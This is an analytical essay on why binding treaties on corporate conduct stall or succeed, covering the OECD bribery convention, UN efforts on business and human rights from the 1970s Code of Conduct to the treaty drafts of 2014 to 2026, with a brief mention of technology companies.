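# Why binding treaties on corporate conduct stall or succeed, and the prospects for AI treaties

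## How a treaty binds companies and where it can stall

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to use treaties to control what companies do across borders, including bribing foreign officials, selling tobacco and harming workers and neighbours in poorer countries. Nearly every country has joined the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, has a working convention against foreign bribery. But states at the United Nations have argued for five decades over binding human rights rules for companies without adopting any. Some governments and researchers now want treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), a technology led by a small number of companies, and the earlier attempts offer some guide to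 how such treaties might fare.

### Duties on states and duties on companies

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaty-making, only states, not companies, conclude treaties. A state is a party to a treaty once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. In an agreement about corporate conduct, states therefore usually promise each other to regulate companies, and each state then passes and enforces its own law.

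The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) follows this pattern. Each party must make it a crime under its own law to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business, and must make "legal persons" liable too. *Legal Person Liability is a Key Component of the Emerging Rules* explains that these are organisations, such as corporations, that have legal rights and obligations. A French company that bribes a minister abroad therefore breaks French law but not the convention, which binds only states. France would breach the convention if it had no such law.

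Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, calls this indirect regulation and argues that even treaties with direct-sounding language tend to work the same way. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, on air travel, a carrier "shall be liable" for certain injuries to passengers. Legally, this clause obliges states to have their courts apply the rule. In the United Kingdom such a treaty has no effect on an airline until Parliament legislates, while in the United States the Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land. Under indirect regulation, company managers are legally required to follow only the national laws of the places where they operate. A direct duty would expose the company to action by an international institution, possibly one that states create years later.

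Direct duties on private actors exist, mainly for war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. After the Second World War, tribunals at Nuremberg tried managers of German companies for such crimes, but had no jurisdiction over the companies. The Global Campaign to Reclaim People's Sovereignty, Dismantle Corporate Power and Stop Impunity wants direct duties to reach much further. Its paper *Arguments for Establishing Proper and Direct Obligations for Transnational Corporations* (2022) calls for them in the human rights treaty now under negotiation at the UN, citing decades of impunity. The frustration extends beyond campaigners. In *Business and Human Rights* (2007), Ruggie wrote that the state-based system had struggled for more than a generation to adjust to the reach of transnational corporations.

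Vázquez sees no conceptual bar to imposing duties directly on companies but doubts that it would work. If an international body could enforce the duties effectively, states would lose the final say over whether their own nationals comply. At present, a government that decides to depart from a rule can shield its citizens and companies, and Vázquez adds that such departures are one way international law changes. If nobody could enforce the duties, companies would probably ignore them. States keep many promises that no court can enforce, partly because they are few, deal with each other constantly and agreed to the rules themselves, whereas companies are far more numerous and would not have agreed to the rules.

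*In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law* (2020) argues instead that every social actor, including businesses, must respect human dignity, and that national courts could apply international standards to companies within their jurisdiction. That would ease the worry about state control, but it would also bring back the dependence on national courts that campaigners want to escape. In the best-known early case, the UN Commission on Human Rights shelved a draft set of direct corporate duties in 2004. Vázquez himself attributes this largely to business lobbying, so the case does not establish that states rejected direct duties to protect their own control.

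### From mandate to enforcement

A treaty on corporate conduct goes through roughly eight stages and can fail at any of them: mandate, negotiation, adoption, signature, ratification, entry into force, national law and enforcement.

The mandate is a decision by an international body to open negotiations on a stated subject. Opponents can block it, or accept a loosely worded one and contest its meaning later. The UN talks on plastic pollution have run into the second problem. The resolution that started them called for an approach covering the full life cycle of plastics, but according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press story of December 2026, the chair's latest paper includes optional wording that would exclude production limits from the treaty's scope.

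Negotiations can go on indefinitely. The plastics talks began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Four years later, about 100 countries want the treaty to address production growth, the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on it, and the European Union has ruled out a treaty that covers only waste. Delegates meet again in March 2027.

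The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a treaty's text. A text can fail at this stage even when most governments support it. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved draft rules that combined a global fuel standard with a price on ships' emissions. Members postponed adoption in October 2025, and Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that they met again in December 2026 without voting on the draft. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the supporters, and the United States and Saudi Arabia as leaders of the group that blocked the draft in 2025.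 The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the second delay to a handful of countries. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), some delegations also reopened the question of mandate, arguing that the treaty annex the new rules would amend has no room for mandatory payments. Talks will continue on a weaker text, and the rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest.

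Once states have adopted a treaty, they can sign it to signal that they intend to join. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), signing usually creates no positive duties, though a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to the treaty's obligations later, when it ratifies. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. There is generally no deadline, so a government can take credit for signing and never ratify. Seven states and the EU signed the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* between December 2025 and June 2026, and by August the Dutch government's treaty database listed no ratifications. The gap is too short to be a sign of failure, but no rule requires the signatories to ratify.

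The delay has been longer for the Malabo Protocol, which the African Union adopted in June 2014. The protocol would give a planned African court jurisdiction over crimes by corporations, a rare attempt to impose duties directly on companies and have a court enforce them. It needs fifteen ratifications, and the South African news service Legalbrief reported the first, by Angola. The African Union also adopted a cybersecurity convention that month, and EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* records that it reached the fifteen ratifications it needed in May 2023, nearly nine years later. The protocol's slower progress fits Vázquez's expectation that states will resist direct duties, but it is weak evidence because the protocol also covers crimes by individuals, and governments may be hesitating over those.

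A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The bribery convention required ratification by five of the ten largest OECD exporters, which together had to account for at least 60 per cent of the ten countries' combined exports. On the figures in the convention's annex, the five largest exporters other than the United States held 57.6 per cent, and the five largest other than Germany held 59.8 per cent. Either country could therefore have blocked this route by itself, and no other country on the list could. A fallback clause allowed willing ratifiers to bring the convention into force among themselves after the end of 1998.

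Each government must then implement the treaty at home. Some lack the expertise or money to write the laws that a treaty requires, a problem that the UN Secretary-General raised in 2000. Others may pass a law but not use it, since a prosecution can make one of their own exporters lose a contract. Article 5 of the OECD convention addresses this problem by forbidding considerations of "national economic interest" in bribery investigations and prosecutions. Article 12 commits the parties to systematic follow-up, which they carry out through peer review. The other parties examine each party's compliance and usually publish a report. A party can withdraw from the convention on one year's notice.

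### Consensus, votes and soft law

The decision rule affects where a treaty stalls. Under consensus, negotiators adopt a text when no state formally objects, so a single determined government can hold it up. Under voting, a set majority can adopt the text over objections. But the majority cannot make the outvoted states ratify a new treaty, so a vote may only move the obstacle from adoption to ratification. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a related reason for avoiding a vote in December 2026. Gao reports him saying that a forced decision could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. That risk is real, but seeking unity also gave opponents a second delay and a weaker text.

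States that cannot agree on a binding instrument often settle for soft law, meaning guidelines, principles or declarations that they endorse without legal obligation. The OECD uses both forms. Its Decisions bind all members except those that abstain, while its Recommendations are political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. Soft law can replace a treaty or lead to one. In May 1997 the OECD's council recommended that members make foreign bribery a crime, and by November the same governments had adopted a binding convention against it. A text's legal form is also a poor guide to how demanding it is. A framework convention, for example, is binding but sets only general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, guidelines or meetings of the parties.

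### The competition problem

A government that dislikes bribery or pollution may still hesitate to restrain its companies if their foreign rivals are unrestrained. An example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows why. Two exporting states each choose whether to restrain their firms. If both do, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one does, it earns 0 because its firms lose business to the other state's firms, and the other state earns 4. The table gives one state's earnings in this situation and in two variations on it.

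| Other state | This state | No treaty | Treaty with a penalty of 2 | Same treaty, with an outside rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Restrains | Does not | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not | Restrains | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Does not | Does not | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Without a treaty, each of the two states does better by leaving its firms unrestrained, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state restrains its firms, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does not. So both leave their firms unrestrained and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by restraining them.

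Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on any party that fails to restrain its firms. If the other state keeps the rule, a state gets 3 for keeping it too and 2 (4 minus the penalty) for breaking it. If the other state breaks the rule, the payoffs are 0 for restraint and −1 for breaking it too. Restraint is then the better choice in both cases, so neither state incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

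The outcome is a level playing field, in which competing companies face the same legal constraints. This was an aim of the bribery convention, whose preamble states that bribery distorts competition and that equivalence among the parties' measures is "an essential object and purpose".

The problem returns if a third exporting state stays outside the treaty. Suppose its firms take business worth 2 from each state that restrains its own firms, and none from a state that does not. Mutual restraint now earns each party only 1, while a party that breaks the rule earns 2 even after the penalty. Both therefore break it and end at −1, which is worse than having no treaty, so both have a reason to withdraw. To restore restraint, the parties would have to raise the penalty above 3 or bring the outsider in. The outsider has little reason to join, since its extra business comes from the others' restraint.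 This shift of forbidden conduct to actors outside a treaty is called leakage, and economists have tried to measure it for bribery. The export threshold in the bribery convention partly addressed the problem, because unless an exporter volunteered, it did not have to carry the obligations until several of its main rivals had accepted them too.

Host states, the countries where foreign companies operate, can face similar pressure. Vázquez describes the fear of a race to the bottom, in which poor countries relax their rules to attract investment.

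The model assumes that a breach is always penalized, but in practice other states must detect it and be willing to punish it. If they catch only some breaches, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion, so a penalty of 2 deters the two original states only if the chance of detection is above one half. The model also has the states choose only once, while real governments deal with each other repeatedly. Vázquez lists what a state risks by breaking its word: retaliation, a reputation that puts off future treaty partners, the weakening of a rule it benefits from, and damage to the legal system as a whole. These risks can restrain states even where no formal penalty exists.

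The assumption that both states prefer mutual restraint to none is even more doubtful. An oil-producing state may lose from a cap on plastics even if every other country accepts it, and would then have no reason to agree to a penalty. The numbers also leave out people harmed abroad. Vázquez doubts that home states, where the companies are based, are eager to burden their own firms for the benefit of foreigners, so mutual restraint on human rights may be worth much less than 3 to the governments that would have to enforce it. Companies do not always resist binding rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, regretted the lack of agreement at the IMO because its members want one global rule instead of several regional ones and want certainty before they invest in cleaner ships.

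To explain why a particular treaty succeeded or stalled, one needs to know who sponsored it, whether the sponsor's own companies were already under similar rules, who opposed it, and whether it could work without its opponents. It also matters what the treaty required and of whom, since a duty to pass a criminal law is easier for a government to accept than a cap on a major export. Finally, it matters how the parties check compliance, because a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are following the rules has little reason to keep following them itself.

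## Three United Nations attempts before 2014

Before the current treaty talks opened in 2014, UN bodies tried three times to set worldwide standards for companies. Governments negotiated a Code of Conduct from 1977 until 1992, an expert body approved a set of draft Norms in 2003, and the Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011. Only the Guiding Principles won governments' support, and they are not legally binding.

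### The Code of Conduct

In 1972 Chile's president, Salvador Allende, told the UN General Assembly that the American telephone company ITT had interfered in his country's politics. According to *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (Sauvant, 2014), whose author worked on the talks as a UN official, the speech galvanised other governments. Many developing countries had recently become independent, nationalisations of foreign companies were near their peak, and oil exporters had just shown how much bargaining power producers could have as a group. In 1974 the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, made up of governments. The Commission made a code of conduct its highest priority, and a working group began negotiating in January 1977, aiming for consensus.

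Each bloc mainly wanted rules that bound others. Developing countries were nearly all host states, and in the early 1980s they supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's foreign direct investment (investment that gives a company control of productive assets abroad). They wanted to constrain foreign companies without limiting their own freedom to decide how to treat those companies. Western governments, home to most of the companies, wanted to protect their investors in developing countries. They also wanted to quiet public criticism of multinationals, and several were close to trade unions that feared companies would move jobs abroad. The Soviet bloc sided with the developing countries but wanted its own state-owned firms exempted from the Code.

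This left room for a bargain, with duties for companies in exchange for duties for host governments. Negotiators made quick progress on the companies' duties. By 1982 they had fully agreed on two-thirds of the 71 provisions, including those on human rights, tax, consumer protection and disclosure. Western governments could accept most of this because it went little further than the voluntary guidelines they had adopted at the OECD in 1976. But those guidelines, and a similar declaration at the International Labour Organization in 1977, had also eased the pressure from unions, so Western governments had less to gain from a UN code.

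The host governments' obligations were much harder to agree on. Western governments wanted the Code to confirm that international law guarantees foreign investors a minimum standard of treatment. Developing countries refused, partly because they had played no role in making that law. Latin American governments held to the Calvo doctrine, under which foreign investors get the same treatment as local ones and take their disputes to local courts. Western governments wanted investors to have access to international arbitration. Developing countries thought "adequate compensation" was enough for nationalisation, with their own courts settling any dispute, while Western governments insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation under international law.

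Governments also disagreed about the code's legal status, for similar reasons. Developing countries wanted binding duties for companies but not for themselves, and the draft carried both "should" and "shall" in brackets. Former negotiators told Sauvant that they had tacitly expected a voluntary code, but governments still fought over monitoring. Each side wanted strong monitoring of the other's duties and weak monitoring of its own. Western governments feared that even a mild procedure could eventually turn the Commission into a tribunal for their companies.

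Governments also disagreed about which enterprises the Code should cover. The Soviet bloc argued that state-owned firms already answered to governments and served wider social goals. Western governments, above all the United States, wanted the same rules for every firm, whoever owned it. The draft text (United Nations, 1983) still had competing definitions of a transnational corporation in square brackets.

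After 1983 the negotiators reached no further formal agreement. In 1985 a group of advisers from business, unions, universities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote compromise wording for the main open points, assuming the Code would be voluntary, but governments did not take it up. In May 1990 the chair of the talks, Miguel Marin-Bosch of Mexico, asked Western delegates what wording they could accept and put their suggestions into a new draft. The United States and United Kingdom rejected that draft too, which suggests that the wording was by then not the main obstacle.

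Both sides' interests had changed. Mexico's debt crisis of 1982 spread to other developing countries, which then needed foreign money that would not add to their debts. John Ruggie, who led the UN's later work on the subject, wrote in a 2014 piece for the Institute for Human Rights and Business that by the mid-1980s these countries were competing for foreign investment. This resembles the race to the bottom that Vázquez describes. Sauvant writes that developing countries also changed their minds, because several East Asian economies had grown quickly with foreign investment and officials elsewhere had become more confident in dealing with foreign companies.

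Western governments, meanwhile, had found another way to protect their investors. Under a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and an investor can usually take a host government to international arbitration. Sauvant reports that, of the treaties still in effect in 2013, governments had concluded 371 by the end of the 1980s and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. These treaties gave home states binding protection for their companies without guidelines on how those companies should behave.

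The United States had once been more open to UN rules. In 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for balanced principles for companies and governments, though he thought a binding treaty unlikely soon. The United States later sponsored a UN agreement on illicit payments, which failed. But in March 1991 the US government asked its embassies to lobby quietly against further talks on the Code, which it called "a relic of another era". It told them to approach officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the UN. Consultations in July 1992 showed that neither developed nor developing countries wanted to continue.

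In *Codifying Corporate Accountability*, an article in a magazine critical of multinationals, Collins (1990) had already named the United States as the main obstacle. The embassy campaign supports her view, but many host governments had also stopped supporting the Code. Sauvant thinks any chance the Code had was gone by the early 1980s.

### The draft Norms

The next attempt came from the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of experts who reported to the governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights. In August 2003 the experts approved the *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*. Under the Norms, states would have kept primary responsibility for human rights, but companies would have had to respect, promote and protect them within their "spheres of activity and influence".

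The Norms would have required companies to pay wages that allowed an adequate standard of living, avoid benefiting from forced labour or war crimes, and write the Norms into their contracts with suppliers. Companies would have had to report regularly and accept monitoring by the UN and other bodies. They would also have owed "prompt, effective and adequate reparation" to people they harmed, nearly the same formula that Western governments had demanded for nationalised companies. National courts or international tribunals would have applied the rules. The Norms were to cover any business that had a relation with a transnational corporation or whose impact was not entirely local.

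The Norms were an experts' draft and so had no legal force. Kinley and Chambers (2006), in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, supported them as a first step and thought the Norms might one day become a treaty addressed to companies but binding on states. The Norms alarmed business groups. In early 2004 John Cridland of the Confederation of British Industry wrote to government ministers that it was wrong to suggest firms were generally involved in widespread abuse, and asked where the evidence was. His organisation particularly objected to making firms answerable for what suppliers and governments did.

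Other critics objected to the draft on legal grounds. According to the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner on Human Rights* (2005), employer groups, many states and some businesses argued that only states have legal obligations under human rights law, and that a company might have to meet treaty standards its host state had never ratified. They also said that some rights require a choice between competing public interests, which a democratic government is better placed to make, and that governments might use companies' duties as an excuse to neglect their own.

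Supporters, who included NGOs, some states and some businesses, argued that the Norms would hold competing companies to the same standards and help people whose governments were unwilling or unable to protect them. A group of companies was testing the Norms in its operations. In CETIM's *Draft Norms on Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations* (2004), two NGOs called the text much improved but complained that it left essential matters unresolved.

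The UN Commission on Human Rights set the Norms aside in April 2004. The first draft of its decision, *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004), credited the Norms with "useful elements and ideas" but denied them legal standing. In July, ECOSOC affirmed in a decision of the same name (2004) that the Commission had never requested the Norms, that they had no legal standing and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor companies under them.

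Vázquez attributes this outcome largely to business lobbying. Kinley and Chambers also write that companies had already raised their concerns with governments, and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the draft decision weeks after the Confederation's letter. But Ethiopia, Ghana, Mexico and South Africa were also sponsors, so this was not simply rich countries protecting their companies. Some sponsors may have wanted work on the subject to continue, since the same decision asked the High Commissioner to report on existing standards so that the Commission could consider how to strengthen them.

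### The Guiding Principles

In 2005 the Commission voted to ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a special representative on business and human rights. Forty-nine states voted in favour, and the United States, Australia and South Africa voted against. The United States complained of an "anti-business agenda" at the UN, while South Africa thought the resolution too weak. The Secretary-General appointed Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard. In his interim report of February 2006 he concluded that the UN should abandon the Norms.

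Ruggie proposed a framework with three parts in 2008 and developed it into the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, endorsed them in 2011, unanimously, as Backer (2014), in *John Ruggie on the Framework for a New Business and Human Rights*, notes. The three parts are:

- **The state duty to protect.** States must protect people from human rights abuses by companies, through law, policy and enforcement. This restates obligations that states already have.
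- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies should avoid infringing the rights of others. They are to do this through human rights due diligence, which means checking their activities for risks to people and acting on what they find.
- **Access to remedy.** People whom companies harm should have effective ways to obtain redress, in court or elsewhere.

The Norms would have given companies some of the same kinds of duties as states. Ruggie's principles instead kept legal duties with states and gave companies a narrower responsibility that international law does not impose. The Council set up a working group to follow up by promoting the principles, making two official country visits a year and holding an annual forum. Ruggie told Sauvant that he had always meant parts of the principles to become law over time. He pointed to export credit agencies that had made parts of them compulsory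 and to a US reporting requirement for investors in Myanmar.

### Ruggie's case against a single treaty

In May 2008, Ruggie explained why he had not recommended a comprehensive treaty. He said that states agreed on little more than "we need to do something about this problem". He did not oppose treaties in general, and thought that one might suit specific parts of the subject.

His first objection was that a treaty would take too long. The UN had taken 22 years to produce its non-binding declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, and victims of corporate abuse needed help sooner. He also feared that negotiations would get in the way of quicker measures. Reluctant governments could refuse to change their own laws by saying they did not want to pre-empt the treaty, and the talks would take up the limited staff and money of governments, NGOs and companies. He thought the treaty's standards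 would probably be only as strong as the least willing governments would accept, and companies under pressure to do better could reply that they were following international law.

His third reservation was enforcement, for which he saw four options:

- **An international court for companies.** Ruggie thought nobody could regard this as realistic for the foreseeable future.
- **Host states.** Those that have ratified human rights treaties must already protect people from companies, and a further treaty would hardly move the ones that fail to do so. The rest had no obvious reason to join.
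- **Home states.** They may already regulate much of what their companies do abroad. Many other states would see compulsory action of this kind as interference, so pushing for it could reduce what home states can do now.
- **A UN committee.** It would have to oversee 77,000 transnational corporations, some 800,000 subsidiaries and millions of suppliers, when existing committees struggled to keep up with 192 states.

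The main reply is that voluntary standards leave victims without a remedy. Supporters of the Norms had made this point in a consultation that the High Commissioner's office began in 2004. They said that voluntary schemes work for well-intentioned companies but do not cover others, and that no independent body supervises the schemes or guarantees redress. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Counterbalancing disproportionate power*, a later response to Ruggie, argues that a treaty could create a system of cross-border remedies and would complement the Guiding Principles.

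Ruggie's framework includes access to remedy but depends largely on states to provide it. If a host state's courts are weak or its government is unwilling to act, a victim may need to sue in the company's home state. The Guiding Principles do not oblige that state to hear the case, but a treaty could. Ruggie's arithmetic counts strongly against a committee that reviews every company, but much less against a treaty that requires national courts to hear claims. The remaining disagreement is over whether home states would accept such a duty and host states would tolerate it. Ruggie doubted both, and his critics have not yet shown that he was wrong.

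### Disputes that recurred

All three attempts faced disputes over whether standards for companies should be binding and who should enforce them. Enforcement seems to have been harder to settle. Governments could not agree on how to monitor even a voluntary Code, and when they set aside the Norms, they expressly ruled out monitoring by the experts who had written them. They endorsed the Guiding Principles, which created no body to judge individual companies. Weak enforcement may not be the only reason Ruggie succeeded, because he had also consulted governments, companies and campaigners for years.

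A third recurring question was how to divide responsibility between states and companies. Negotiators of the Code tried to trade duties for companies against duties for states, critics of the Norms feared that governments would pass their duties on to business, and Ruggie assigned each a separate role. The question of which businesses to cover varied more between the attempts. Negotiators of the Code argued about state-owned firms, while business groups objected that the Norms reached into supply chains. The Guiding Principles apply to all businesses.

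Disagreement over protecting foreign investors had done much to block the Code, but the later attempts did not cover the issue. By 2003 Western governments had already secured that protection through bilateral treaties. This removed a source of conflict, but it probably also made a binding instrument harder to obtain, because the countries and campaigners who wanted to impose duties on companies could no longer offer investor protection in return.

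## The business and human rights treaty negotiations since 2014

On 26 June 2014, three years after endorsing the Guiding Principles, the Human Rights Council voted to try again for a binding treaty. Resolution 26/9 created a working group, open to every UN member state, to draft one on "transnational corporations and other business enterprises". By October 2026 the group had met twelve times without agreeing on a text. Every chair has come from Ecuador, and the current one plans to publish a new draft in February 2027.

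### The vote on resolution 26/9

Ecuador and South Africa sponsored the resolution, with support from Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela, Mohamadieh reported at the time in *Human Rights Council*. Ecuador knew from experience how hard it can be to make a foreign company pay. In 2011 one of its courts had ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay billions of dollars over pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had hardly any assets in the country, and in March 2014 a US federal judge ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers had won the judgment by fraud. In 2013 the US Supreme Court had also narrowed the Alien Tort Statute, which foreigners had used to sue companies in American courts.

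IHRB's *UN Human Rights Council Resolutions on a Business Human Rights Treaty* (2014), a briefing from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, lists how each member of the Council voted. By UN regional group, the result was:

| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 6 |
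| Western Europe and others | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 13 |

The resolution passed with the support of fewer than half of the Council's 47 members, which was enough because abstentions do not count. The nine EU states on the Council voted against it, as did the United States, Japan and South Korea. Most of the world's large multinationals were based in these countries. China, India and Russia voted in favour, although they also had large companies. Most Latin American members, including Brazil and Mexico, abstained. The next day the Council adopted by consensus a resolution led by Norway that supported the Guiding Principles, so it now had two processes, one of which the main home states opposed.

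A footnote to resolution 26/9 has caused trouble ever since. It defines "other business enterprises" as those with a transnational character in their operations and excludes "local businesses registered in terms of relevant domestic law". Ruggie pointed out that a treaty that followed the footnote would have covered the foreign brands that bought clothes from the factories in Rana Plaza, but not the local factory owners. Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh, collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers.

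Supporters of the footnote distinguished between local and transnational firms because a government can already regulate a purely local firm, while a transnational company can keep its profits and management in another country. The footnote also protected supporters' own companies. The treaty would not have covered an Indian manufacturer that sold only in India, so India would have given up little by voting for it.

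### A claim against a parent company

The working group spent its first two sessions on general discussion. The chair then issued a set of "elements" in 2017 and a first full text, the zero draft, in July 2018, according to the timeline in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN binding treaty*. Revised drafts followed in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and an updated draft in July 2023.

Suppose a farmer lives downstream from a copper mine in a host state. A dam at the mine leaks, and toxic waste ruins her well and fields. The local subsidiary that runs the mine has few assets. Its parent company, based in a wealthy home state, sets the safety budget. The farmer expects little from her own country's courts and wants to sue the parent company in its home state.

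In 2026, Franciscans International, a Catholic human rights organisation, visited communities along the East African Crude Oil Pipeline in Uganda. It found small farmers still waiting, almost a decade later, for the compensation they had agreed to, and it reports that attempts to go to court have faced indefinite delays.

**Scope.** The farmer first needs the treaty to cover the company. The 2017 elements left "transnational corporation" undefined and focused on activities with a transnational character. The zero draft did too, and it defined those activities as any for-profit activity involving actions, people or effects in at least two countries. The mine would qualify because of its foreign parent. If a purely local company had owned it, the same leak might have fallen outside the treaty. Since 2019 the drafts have covered all business activities, including transnational ones, which would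 remove this difference between victims. Some governments still object to this broader scope because it goes beyond a literal reading of the footnote.

The 2017 elements would have placed duties to prevent abuses directly on companies as well as on states. Drafts since 2018 have regulated companies indirectly, as the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention does. They would require states to pass laws mandating human rights due diligence, so a parent company that never checked the safety of a subsidiary's dam, for example, would break its home state's law. The zero draft allowed governments to exempt some small and medium-sized firms. Later drafts instead let governments adjust companies' duties to their size and the risks they pose.

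The zero draft of the treaty would have let victims sue either where the harm happened or where the company was based, and later drafts have kept the second option. In some common-law countries, however, a judge can decline a case because a foreign court is better placed to hear it, a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The 2021 draft would have stopped judges from declining victims' cases on that ground.

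A court in the company's home state must decide which country's law to apply, which can determine how long a victim has to sue and how much they can recover. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, though victims of environmental damage have a choice. The treaty's zero draft applied the law of the court hearing the case by default and let victims ask for the law of the company's home state. The next three drafts also let them ask for the law of the place where the harmful acts occurred.

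Victims gain little by suing a parent company if only its subsidiary is legally responsible. The treaty's zero draft would have made a company liable for harm in its chain of business if it controlled the operation, had a close relationship with the firm at fault and a direct connection to the harm, or should have foreseen the risk. The 2021 draft would have made a company liable for failing to prevent abuse by a business partner if it controlled, managed or supervised that partner, or should have foreseen the abuse. A farmer harmed by a subsidiary could then, for example, rely on the parent's control of the subsidiary's safety budget. The 2023 draft requires states to set up a system of liability but leaves them more room to decide when a parent is liable for a subsidiary.

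She could already bring such a claim in some home states. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The treaty would make the most difference where courts do not hear such cases or victims cannot predict whether courts will hear them.

The drafts have also become less ambitious about international enforcement. The 2017 elements raised the possibility of an international court for transnational corporations. The zero draft instead proposed a committee of experts to review states' reports, with a separate optional protocol on national complaint bodies. Ruggie's objection that a UN committee could never oversee every company does not apply to a committee that supervises states, but it could not order anyone to compensate victims.

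The current draft also drops environmental language that appeared in earlier versions, and many delegations want it back, according to the International Service for Human Rights' *Transnational corporations treaty must prioritise people and planet over corporate interests*. The omission could matter a great deal to someone with a claim over a polluted well, depending on whether a court treats the pollution as an abuse of a recognised right, such as the right to health.

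The treaty would cover technology companies without a special clause, because the drafts define business activities to include those carried out by electronic means. In 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre held an event, *Beyond self-regulation*, on whether the treaty could hold the technology sector to account. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* lists Palantir, an American data analytics company, with Chevron and Total among the companies the treaty should cover. Someone whom police wrongly detained because of faulty software could in principle follow the same steps as the farmer, but might find it harder to prove the case, because the supplier could blame the police and the evidence might be in confidential code and data. The drafts address harm to people's rights and set no technical limits on what companies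 may build.

### What governments and lobbies want

The United States opposed the project from the start. In 2014 its delegate said that a treaty process would undermine the Guiding Principles, which governments needed more time to put into practice. He said the United States would not participate and encouraged others to stay away too. American diplomats attended in 2021, but they found the draft too prescriptive and asked for a different approach. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Human Rights Council in February 2025. It could still join the treaty talks, which are open to all UN members, but there is little reason to expect its support.

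The main employers' bodies, the International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce, prefer the Guiding Principles, as the United States does. They have argued that the drafts would create legal uncertainty, extend national courts' reach too far and discourage investment in poorer countries, and that singling out transnational companies is unfair. Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN treaty on business and human rights* reports that at the April 2026 consultations, business representatives opposed binding obligations in the article on the treaty's purpose and recommended voluntary approaches.

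Campaign groups object to business organisations attending the talks at all. Friends of the Earth Europe published a campaigner's accusation that business lobbies had threatened governments in the global South and attacked the chair. Business groups are clearly trying to influence the talks, as campaigners are, but business lobbying cannot explain all of the opposition to the treaty, because governments also have their own reasons to oppose it.

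The European Union's position has been less clear. At the first session in 2015 it wanted the treaty to cover all businesses, failed to get the programme of work changed, and left. It later returned, but for years it made mostly general comments because its member governments had not given it a mandate to negotiate. Drafts since 2019 have covered all businesses, as it wanted, but it still has not committed to a treaty, which suggests that scope was never its only concern. In Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), Austrian campaigners complained that their government had stayed silent and called on it to take an active part.

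China voted for the talks in 2014, but the vote committed it only to negotiate, and a footnote in the resolution excluded local firms. It has since been wary of much in the drafts. Its delegates have stressed national sovereignty, flexibility for each country's legal system and the needs of developing countries, and they have resisted giving courts wide power over conduct abroad. China now has many companies operating in other countries, so a treaty that relied on courts in companies' home countries would place duties on China as well as on Western governments.

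The African group has provided much of the support for the treaty, and South Africa remains one of its leading advocates. Many African governments want to keep to the footnote in resolution 26/9, which limits the treaty to businesses with transnational operations. They see the resolution as a response to foreign companies that can leave with their profits, and they do not want the treaty to burden small local businesses. The Global Campaign, which argues for direct duties on companies, also wants the treaty to focus on transnational corporations.

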